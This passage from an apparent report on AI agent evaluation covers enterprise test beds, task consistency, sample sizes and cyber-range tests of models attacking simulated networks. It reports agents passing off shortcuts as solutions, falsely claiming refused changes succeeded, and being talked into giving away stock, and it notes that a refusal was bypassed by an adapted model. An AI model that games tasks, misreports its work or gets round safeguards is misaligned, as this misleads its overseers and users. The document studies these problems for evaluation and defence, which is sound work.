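The trial also doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections. Agents have done less well when people pushed back. In Project Vend, which Kapoor and colleagues include in their review of long trials, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop. At first it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false information and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but *Wall Street Journal* journalists still persuaded it to give away all its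 products.

A single failure is no more conclusive than a single success. In another trial from the same review, Claude Code and Codex each tried to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its model could solve problems of a kind it had never seen in training.

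## How to build a realistic enterprise test bed

A trial in a live system is expensive to repeat, and an agent's mistake in accounting software can send money to the wrong account. Testers who want hundreds of runs need a test bed that reproduces the difficulties of a real system and can be reset after each run.

### Six ways to build one

| Method | Hidden rules | Reset | Grading | Privacy | Cost | Isolation |
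|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's developer instance | Real rule engine, and testers can add rules | Testers reload the records, but the vendor controls updates | Queries to the platform's database | Invented data | Access often free, setup takes work | Needs a connection to the vendor |
| Self-hosted business software | Real defaults, plus added rules | Complete | Direct database queries | Invented or public data | No licence fee if open source, but filling it with data takes work | Can run offline |
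| Purpose-built mock | Only those somebody wrote | Complete | Full access to the data | Invented data | High at first, then low | Can run offline |
| Simulation by a language model | Those in its instructions, applied unevenly | Same starting facts, different responses | Often needs another model as judge | Depends on the facts used | Quick to build, costs more per run | No business system to damage |
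| Reconstruction of recorded work | Those the recording revealed | Depends on the rebuilt software | The real outcome can help | Needs consent and redaction | One real attempt, then rebuilding | Depends on the rebuilt software |
| Staging copy of a live system | Nearly all, including forgotten ones | Slow | Hard, because nobody knows every correct change | Real personal data | High | Risky if links to live services remain |

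A vendor's developer instance runs the same rule engine as its customers' systems. *World of Workflows* and *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) both use one from ServiceNow. The second paper adds nine tables and 25 hidden rules for them, some of which trigger others. Its researchers know every rule because they wrote them all, and they reload the same records before each run. However, such instances start nearly empty. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) criticizes vendors' sandboxes for containing little data and no history, so an agent tested in one won't encounter a second Norvik Tools record. The vendor can also update the software between runs.

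Self-hosting removes that last problem, because the testers control the whole system and can freeze its version. But most of the suitable products are open source, so a company that runs SAP or Oracle learns less about its own software from the tests.

Testers control everything in a mock, but they have to anticipate everything it needs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses mocks of nine business areas, in which rules reject some calls and a careless agent can corrupt another customer's records. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* generates a whole fictional company from four settings and a random seed, so its creators know the exact answer to every question. Builders can also leave something out, as in MedAgentBench, which confirms orders without saving them.

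A language model that simulates the software can respond to actions nobody planned for, but in OccuBench a poor simulator cut agents' average success from 68% to 29%. Testers can also reconstruct tasks from real work, but they must leave out whatever they cannot rebuild, which is why EnterpriseClawBench kept only 16% of its recorded tasks.

A staging copy duplicates a company's own system so that its engineers can try out updates. It has the real system's duplicate records and the rules that nobody remembers writing, but it also has real salaries and bank details, and perhaps a working connection to the bank. Masking the personal data helps, but if the masking program gives both Norvik Tools records the same new name, it removes the problem the agent was meant to be tested on.

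Self-hosted software with added rules is probably the best choice for experiments, because testers can change one thing at a time and inspect every record. A staging copy is better for a last check before deployment, when the company wants to find problems it didn't think of.

### Keeping the parts of a test consistent

When people write a task's instruction, starting state, reference solution and validator separately, the four can describe different tasks. An instruction might require delivery by Friday when the only supplier in the database takes eight days, and the validator might check the quantity but not the date. The validator would then fail an agent that reports the problem and pass one that orders the goods late. Rana and Ivanov call this artifact drift. Anchor, their method for building tasks, prevents much of it by generating all four parts from a single solved specification.

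Suppose a furniture wholesaler has to fill customer orders. An expert describes the decisions (how many chairs to buy from each supplier), the rules (delivery dates, minimum orders) and the aim (usually to spend as little as possible). An engineer writes this as a constraint program, a list of unknown quantities and the limits on them. A script fills in customers, prices and stock levels at random. Then a solver, software that searches for the best solution, either proves that a plan is the cheapest or rejects the case.

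Anchor turns each solved case into a task. One generator writes the instruction, another fills the Odoo database, a third converts the solver's plan into the reference solution, and a fourth produces the validator. All four use the same delivery date, so their outputs agree on it unless a generator has a bug. The validator accepts any final state that follows the rules and matches the lowest possible cost. If two suppliers charge the same price, the agent may use either. τ-bench, by contrast, accepts only one correct final state per task.

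Rana and Ivanov then checked their 300 ERP-Bench tasks. On every task, an agent that did nothing scored zero and the reference solution got full marks. They used a language model to look for contradictions between the parts of each task. They also looked for trials that obeyed every rule and still beat the solver's optimum, which would reveal an error in the specification or the validator, and found none in 16,159 trials.

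For Anchor, ten practitioners spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews, which yielded 29 workflow patterns. That is far less than the 3,000 hours spent on TheAgentCompany, but the 40 hours don't include the engineers' programming, so the comparison understates the work Anchor took. The script also discarded 457 cases on which the solver ran out of time, so the benchmark may favor problems that are easy to solve.

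The agents obeyed every rule in only about a quarter of trials, but when they did, their plans scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for decision quality. Most of the trouble therefore came from broken rules, and much less from expensive plans. Every harness used the same tasks and validators, so Rana and Ivanov could also compare results across harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 60.7% of tasks at least once in five attempts when it wrote code, 44.3% when it used a browser tool, and 38.3% when it used screenshots and clicks. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude with code but worse in the other two harnesses.

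A consistent test can still be wrong. If the expert forgets that a new bank account needs approval, the instruction, database, solution and validator will all omit that step. The method also works only for tasks whose results appear in the system's records. ERP-Bench's instructions are more explicit than most office requests, but the agent does have to find some company policies that appear only in notes attached to supplier, customer and product records, which makes the tasks more like office work.

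For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) installed fixed versions of 23 open-source business systems and filled them with invented or public data, giving up single-source generation for variety. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the tasks, and experts revised them and carried them out to test the validators. Nearly all of the 106 tasks involve at least two systems, and most take an agent more than 100 steps in a browser.

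The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available points but fully completed only four tasks (3.8%). One small error could make an agent fail several checks. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter the company Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the contact's first and last names, so the program created a private customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her. A report then showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance, which the agent took as confirmation. It lost one of the task's 33 points for the incorrect customer and another nine on checks that depended on that customer.

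All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the validator's mistakes. In another task, Opus failed two checks, but Shi and colleagues describe only one as a genuine error by the agent. If a validator wrongly fails 1% of checks, a perfect agent will fail 14% of 15-check tasks. The 3.8% may therefore be somewhat too low, though validator errors at that rate could not explain most of the failures.

### Where realistic mess comes from

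Testers who invent their own obstacles may choose the wrong ones. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) takes its obstacles from a real attempt. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo over chat for five afternoons. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many desk lamps as it could, and it built two. The researchers rebuilt the first two afternoons as a test in which another copy of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city.

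The researchers began with a conventional program, but every audit revealed a situation its rules didn't cover. The language model instead made things up. In one trial it had the workers fail to find the delivery address, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. So they wrote a file of facts before each trial. Anything the workers had seen stayed the same in every trial, while other facts, such as the stock of a shop nobody visited, varied within a plausible range.

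The simulated city was also too easy. Ahmed and Khalil counted the setbacks in the real chats and told the simulator to match their frequency. For example, in 12 of 19 cases, a shop didn't have what a worker first asked for, or had the wrong kind or too few. When the simulator generated the workers' mistakes itself, it produced only late reports and short detours. An ordinary program now randomly selects when a worker makes a mistake and what kind, and the model acts it out.

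The test has one optional setting, which gives the agent a page of advice of the kind a previous manager might leave, about where to buy parts and who can wire them. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 1.0 lamp per trial without the page and 9.2 with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.6. Missing local knowledge clearly caused many of the failures, but the researchers wrote the advice with GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes in mind, which probably exaggerates that model's gain.

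Counting setbacks in one project gives only rough rates. Technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, and Ahmed and Khalil estimate that it would take 13 such projects to measure the rate to within 10 percentage points. Some simulated rates also differed from those observed. All 44 long car rides ran late in the simulation, compared with four of six in Cairo. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that test scores predict results with real workers.

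A company could use the same method on its own software. It could let an agent attempt some supplier corrections under close supervision, measure how often calls time out or are refused and how often messages go unanswered, and reproduce those rates in the test bed. It would need consent from the people whose messages it reused. The workers in Ahmed and Khalil's study agreed in writing to each use of their messages.

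Companies rarely publish their old code, so Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026) tried to generate some in *Spec2COBOLRot*. GPT-5.4 first writes a clean COBOL program from a description of, for example, a monthly payroll. An expert can still read and check this version. The model then adds bad coding patterns, such as jumps between distant parts of the code, from a library of 26 taken from real programs. It continues until measures like length and number of jumps match those of 14 payroll programs from a working system.

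The aged program should do the same thing as the clean one, but at the smallest program size it did so in only five of nine runs. This is a serious problem because an agent that faithfully translated an altered program would fail a validator based on the clean version. The researchers now recommend checking the output after every round of ageing, which would catch many such changes.

Two experts with decades of experience also found the programs too clean overall, though they recognised some typical patterns. For example, the code lacked the shared data definitions that are everywhere in real COBOL. When Espinasse and colleagues asked for very long programs, the model padded them with near-identical paragraphs. They suggest simulating decades of maintenance instead, by giving the model a list of changes to make one after another. Old code would then be complicated for a reason, such as a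 1994 tax rule that somebody patched in 2003.

### A specification for the supplier payment

The Norvik Tools task shows what a specification might contain. Suppose a tester loads a fictional company's records into a self-hosted business suite. The agent works as an accounts clerk and receives a letter from the supplier with this request: "Norvik Tools has a new bank account. Please update it, get invoice 4417 off hold and tell me what is still open." Six switches control the conditions.

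| Switch | Off | On | Failure that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate record | One Norvik Tools record | Two records, with invoice 4417 on the older one | New account number on the wrong record |
| Approval rule | A new number takes effect at once | The software stores it as a proposal and returns "saved" | Agent reports success while the old number is in force |
| Hold rule | A new number leaves invoices alone | When a new number takes effect, all the supplier's unpaid invoices go back on hold | Agent releases the invoice too early and doesn't look again |
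| Separate roles | The agent's account can do everything | Clerk edits, controller approves, buyer releases holds | Refused calls, and no request to the right person |
| Intermittent service | Every call works | The first update goes through but returns a timeout | Two identical proposals |
| Colleague | Nobody answers questions | An experienced buyer answers them | Agent guesses something the buyer knew |

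With every switch off, this is the four-call task from the clean sandbox. The manual mentions neither the approval rule nor the hold rule, but an agent can detect both with its ordinary tools, because the supplier's page shows the status "proposed" and the invoice's history lists each new hold. The invoice also shows the number of its supplier record. Without such traces, a failure would be weak evidence about the agent's ability.

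Short scripts simulate the controller and the buyer who releases holds. Each acts 15 simulated minutes after receiving a complete request, and the controller rejects any request that lacks the supplier's letter. The simulated clock jumps ahead when the agent chooses to wait.

The colleague is harder to supply. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) list four options in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*: a real person, a replay of recorded answers, a set of rules and a language model. They warn that a simulated person who always cooperates can make an agent look too reliable, while an overly literal one can make it look too weak. A reasonable compromise is to write down the ten or so facts the colleague knows and have a language model phrase each one only when the agent asks about it. The tester should then repeat some runs with a real person to see whether the results change.

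The validator copies the database before the run and compares it with the final state. It allows only three changes: one new account number on the older record, one approval by somebody other than the agent, and one released hold. Any other change, such as a different phone number or a second proposal, counts as a side effect. The validator should also check the access log, because an agent may open another supplier's bank details without changing anything. The validator records separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it caused a side effect, as *World of Workflows* does.

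The test bed should never rely on the agent's report of what it did. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counted 290 runs in which an agent broke a rule and made a false claim, most often that a refused change had gone through. The tester can have the agent finish by filling in a form with the current account number and invoice status, which a program can compare with the database.

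Before any agent starts, a script should confirm that the reference solution passes under all 64 combinations of the switches and that doing nothing always fails. It should also try some deliberately bad solutions, such as editing the newer record or releasing the hold too early. *AgenTest* (2026) adds a check that is useful for larger sets of tasks. Its software confirms that every table, field and value in a task's preconditions exists before searching for suitable records.

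People should do the task too, with the same accounts, tools and time limit. Experienced accounts clerks from other companies can serve as newcomers. A fictional company has no veterans, so the tester has to train some, perhaps by having another group of clerks work in the test bed for two weeks on other tasks. Comparing both groups with the agents shows how much of the agents' failure comes from missing knowledge. Each person should do only one version of the task, since anyone who has met the hold rule will look for it the next time. This makes the human baseline expensive and imprecise. If 12 of 20 newcomers succeed, their true success rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%.

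### Tracing a score to a cause

Turning on one switch at a time shows how much harm each kind of friction does alone, which can mislead when several are present. Suppose an agent always picks the wrong record when there are two and always overlooks the approval rule. Turning on either switch alone lowers its success rate to zero. But in the messy version, where both are on, turning off only one changes nothing because the other still makes every run fail, so a company that fixed only its duplicate records would see no benefit.

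A better plan is to set all six switches at random for each run. Each kind of friction, such as the duplicate record, is then present in about half of the runs, so every run provides information about all six. The tester can also check whether two kinds of friction make each other worse, though measuring that combined effect as precisely as the effect of one switch takes about four times as many runs.

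The last column of the table also provides evidence about why runs fail. If the duplicate record lowers success by 15 points, about 15 more runs in every 100 should end with the new number on the wrong record. If those runs time out instead, the drop has another cause, perhaps a fault in the test bed.

### How many runs a 10-point drop takes

Running each task only once gives an unreliable score. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness in their choice of words, didn't help.

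Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks without the duplicate record and 50% with it. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks needed when the agent tries each task under both conditions:

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

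Here $\delta$ is the drop, 0.10, and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between a task's two scores. If the two scores were unrelated, the variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49, and the tester would need 385 tasks. In practice, a task that is easy without the duplicate tends to be easy with it, which reduces the variance. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, the tester needs 193 tasks.

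Repeating each task reduces the number further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variance, the differences between tasks and the luck of each run. Applied to a comparison with $k$ runs per task in each condition, this gives

$$\sigma_D^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{v_1+v_2}{k}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true drop varies from task to task, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the average variances due to luck. The table assumes a $\tau$ of 20 percentage points and variances of 0.15. A small pilot would give better values.

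| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 | 534 |
| 3 | 110 | 660 |
| 5 | 79 | 790 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,100 |

Repeating each task more times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. Since a realistic task can take many hours to write and a run may cost a few dollars, five repeats are often worthwhile. Even with unlimited repeats, the tester would still need 32 tasks, because the true drop varies from task to task. A tester who had only the Norvik Tools task would need 385 runs in each condition, or 770 in total, and would learn only about that task. It is better to generate a family of tasks with different suppliers, documents and amounts, as Anchor does.

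If none of the six switches has any effect and the comparisons are independent, testing each at a 5% threshold still gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by six lowers that chance to about 5%, but requires about 50% more tasks.

Several mistakes make a test look more precise than it is. One is to count repeats as separate tasks. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 repeats of a task gave only as much information as one to five independent results. Another is to run too few tasks. Kotawala shows that three common formulas and calculators give half the correct number of tasks when a user adjusts their output for paired data in the obvious way. A third is to leave the choice of tasks and settings out of the error bars. In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% intervals that accounted only for random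 variation between runs contained the true score 17% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and settings.

Published experiments are often smaller than these calculations recommend. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares designs for a tax agent on 40 cases with five repeats each, and calls its sample pilot-scale. Under the assumptions in the table, a test of this size could reliably detect a drop of 14 points but not one of 10. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that the smallest difference a comparison on 60 tasks can detect is 10 points. That is the best case, in which the change never turns a failure into a success. Even then, the test would miss a true 10-point drop more than 40% of the time.

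### Reproducibility, the wrong mess and training

Unpredictable service failures and absent colleagues can make realistic tests hard to reproduce, but testers can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance what will vary. A seed can determine which call times out and how long a simulated colleague takes to reply, so that another laboratory can recreate the same conditions exactly. D'Oro and colleagues generate more than 3.2 million variations of their phone tasks this way, and software checks that each one makes sense, is possible and isn't already solved at the start. The agent's own choices still vary, but repeated runs can account for that. A reproducible test bed cannot contain problems that nobody has thought of, which only staging copies and supervised live trials can reveal.

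It is harder to answer the objection that synthetic mess may not match the real kind. The COBOL experts' verdict and the Cairo taxis that always ran late show that builders get details wrong even when they start from real data. Such errors can raise or lower an agent's score. The switches help because the tester can measure the effect of each kind of friction separately and weight it by how often it occurs in the company. Testers can also mix real and synthetic records and ask the company's clerks to pick out the fakes. The best check would be to compare failures in the test bed with failures at work, but hardly anybody has published such a comparison.

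Developers can also train models on any test bed that becomes public, which can raise their scores on it. Surge AI, which builds training environments, trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks from CoreCraft, its mock computer retailer. The model's score on 150 other CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its score on Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses quite different software, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. Surge AI has an interest in showing that its environments teach general skills, but the Toolathlon result does suggest that part of the gain was real ability.

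Keeping the test tasks secret is therefore not enough. A model that has practised on the public version of the Norvik Tools task will have learned to expect a second hold, even if the supplier's name changes. Testers can publish the software that generates the tasks but keep some of the rules private and replace those rules periodically. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* already has four versions of its company with different rules. If a new model does much better under the published rules than under equally difficult private ones, the difference roughly measures how much it gained from training on the test.

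## Friction in tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as break into a company's network. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

If an agent fails because it can't find a menu in an old program, that result is much less useful to a safety tester than to a company that planned to use the agent, because a determined attacker could point out the menu, pay for more attempts or write a better harness.

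A company that rejects a good agent misses some savings, but a tester who overlooks a dangerous ability may lead a developer to release the model without adequate safeguards. Developers therefore sometimes act before a danger is confirmed. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

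The definition of Critical includes friction because it requires the targets to be well protected. Taking over an undefended network in a tidy test is therefore not enough to show that a model is Critical.

### Passing and failing clean and messy tests

Testing a model in both a clean and a messy environment gives four possible combinations of results.

| Clean test | Messy test | What a safety tester can conclude | What a company can conclude |
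|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model has the ability and can use it despite this kind of friction | The agent may be ready for real work if it passes often enough |
| Pass | Fail | The model has the basic ability, and an attacker might be able to remove the obstacle | The agent isn't ready unless the company removes the obstacle |
| Fail | Pass | The model has the ability, and something in the clean test hid it | The clean score is too low |
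| Fail | Fail | The model may lack the ability, or the harness, budget or instructions may have held it back | The agent isn't ready in this configuration |

A model could fail the clean test but pass the messy one if the clean test contains a misleading clue, as the tidy version of METR's file search did for o1.

A model's failure on both tests is reassuring only if the testers tried hard. A model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and an attacker with that rate would need about four attempts on average to succeed. Ruling out a success rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the harness and budget the testers used.

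### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Most of the public evidence on friction and dangerous capabilities comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, originally relied on "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too tidy because they usually involve a handful of connected machines, with few false leads and no monitoring. Much of a real attack is tedious searching. Designers leave this out because human players would find it boring, but it may be where agents get stuck.

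AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours.

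Raising the token budget to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no special skill to achieve this. A 59% gain would take Opus from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. That is consistent with the average of 16 steps in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which also reports the first complete takeovers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for newer models a month later.

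| Model | Maximum tokens per run | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no complete takeover |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 steps on average, complete takeover in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 runs |
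| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Complete takeover in 6 of 10 runs |

Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even these results probably understate what the models could do. Small budgets can hide an ability completely. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its collection of shorter cyber tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures progress over time, because a fixed budget makes old and new models comparable. This limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but failing a task under it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

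AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten runs. This was an improved model, so its success doesn't prove that the first version had the ability. But anyone reassured by the earlier failure would have had to reconsider within weeks.

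Both ranges were easier than many real networks. They lacked active defenders and common security tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also started with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A better-protected network

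AISI then built a range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weaknesses planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them.

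GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this range, at 95% confidence. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported time of 5 hours and 18 minutes came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

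Zero Energy still differed from a real company's network in many ways, some of which made it easier and others harder.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection, but no security team to respond | Raised it |
| A configuration error that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended | Raised it |
| One Windows security feature turned off for technical reasons | Raised it |
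| Few machines, no cloud services, no real users and no old systems | Unclear, because there was less to search but also less to exploit |
| No internet access | Lowered it |
| No human guidance, and limits on budget and harness | Lowered it |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' ability, because a better harness or a human helper could only add to it. But their success rate against real companies could be lower than in the test range, since a security team might have stopped some of the runs. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which will show how much the inside access matters.

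AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. Zero Energy is much better evidence for that rating than The Last Ones, because the models had to find their own way through a protected network. They ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

### Ranges with active defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how an active defender affects an attacking AI agent. They ran the same attacker in the same networks with and without a second AI agent that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them.

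| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Reached every target | Reached none |
| 30 machines | Reached every target | Reached none |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company exercise | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over about 6, at a third of the speed |

The zeros come from the most effective of the three defences the researchers tried: one agent at a bottleneck in the network, an agent on every machine, and one agent with full control of all the machines. Few companies would give an AI agent that much control over the servers that run their payroll. The attacker also had only 60 minutes in the first two networks. Zero Energy's fastest run took more than five hours, so an attacker that achieves nothing in an hour might still succeed by the next day.

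Friction can affect the defender too. A smaller model detected the attacker in the company exercise ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as when there was no defender. Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the military and company exercises and sells such training, so an independent replication would be valuable.

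*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines defences with a more demanding search. It includes web tasks built around 110 security flaws in 15 real applications, and eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. Some networks have antivirus software, simulated security staff or decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The benchmark also contains many services with no flaw to find, on which an agent can waste time.

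GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal network tasks. With hints about where to look and what kind of weakness to expect, its success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. So finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty, and an attacker who already knows the target could succeed much more often with the same model.

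The agents often set off decoys and left signs of their presence. They also missed hidden parts of applications and got different results from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents are not yet reliable attackers, although they found some previously unknown flaws in popular software. GPT-5.5 is two generations behind the models that solved Zero Energy, so its scores are weak evidence about current limits.

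### How a harness changed a ranking

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models. Half of each model's score depended on how well it found flaws in compiled software, and the other half on how far it got in a defended company network. The firm used the network's logs to score attacks, so a model couldn't earn points by claiming success. Claude Mythos scored 74 on finding flaws and 86 on the network attack, for an average of 80. It was the only model to complete the whole attack both with and without a stolen employee login.

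The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the ranking, with a score of 13, when Booz Allen tested the models without a harness. With a harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos without one. The two models may not be equally capable, since Mythos might also have improved with a harness. But a safety tester who saw only the score of 13 would have badly underestimated Sonnet.

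In the office benchmarks, changing the harness moved scores by 10 or 15 points. The effect was probably larger here because the models started with almost no supporting software. Booz Allen concludes that evaluating models alone "materially understates the risk" and recommends testing the model, tools and harness together. The firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the risk looking serious. It later retested newer models and revised the rankings.

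One model in the index declined a task because it had no login, but a version of it adapted for cybersecurity carried out the task. A low score can therefore reflect a refusal that an attacker might get around. This is a good reason to disable safeguards when measuring ability, as AISI did. The safeguards then need a separate test of how well they resist bypass attempts.

Booz Allen also found that models were much worse at finding software flaws in a messy version of the test than in a clean one. Almost every model could find a flaw that the testers had planted in a small piece of software, but nine leading models all scored zero when they had to find a real, unknown flaw in a large software library. The same report also credits Anthropic's best models with spotting that flaw, which makes the finding less clear.

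Newer models do better on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones in tests on real programs and devices. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what is difficult for a model.

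### Tests on real systems

Very few researchers have tested attacking agents on real networks with permission. In a December 2025 study, a team of agents called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a live university network with about 8,000 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that it outperformed nine of the ten human participants. The network had the size and untidiness that ranges leave out, and the people faced the same conditions, so the comparison suggests that real mess doesn't necessarily put agents at a disadvantage to people. It doesn't show that an agent could go unnoticed on a network whose owners had not agreed to the test.

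For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live system but no real data. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

The models found several serious problems that AISI had not known about. One allowed an ordinary user to reach other people's data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the chain using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Nobody had planted these problems, so finding them is better evidence about real systems than finding a weakness planted in a test range.

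People still contributed a good deal to the project. They built a dedicated test for the autonomous agent, and in another approach a security researcher guided the model and approved each action. When the models only read the source code, they produced many false alarms. Some supposed flaws were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already covered others. Only experienced engineers could tell these from real flaws, so this approach took the most staff time, although it had seemed the cheapest. An outside attacker couldn't ask those engineers, but could try a suspected flaw to see if it works.

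AISI also used the staging copy to test security alarms. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one identified some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual.

### Does friction protect real companies?

Good results in a cyber range may not lead to successful attacks on real networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, partly because GPT-5.5 was about as good on several cyber benchmarks. One argument for calm is that real networks are large, confusing and full of exceptions, so the mess that makes agents fail at office work should also make them fail at attacks.

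Attackers can choose their targets, which weakens this argument. An accounts agent has to cope with the records of the company that bought it, but an attacker can skip a difficult company and try the next. Suppose an agent can break into only 20 of 1,000 companies, a 2% success rate, because those 20 run outdated software that nobody monitors. If each attempt costs $170, roughly the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, trying all 1,000 companies costs $170,000, or $8,500 per break-in. An attacker who can identify the 20 weak companies beforehand pays only $170 per break-in.

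An attacker can also help the agent past an obstacle. A run that completes 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones counts as a failure, but a skilled person could take over and do the other ten. Hints doubled GPT-5.5's success on *AgentCyberRange*'s web tasks. Ghanem says AISI's testers sometimes work through a hard task with a model to see how much help it needs. This gives them a better idea of how close the model is to success than the failure rate alone. Measuring how much a model helps a human attacker would require another experiment, comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

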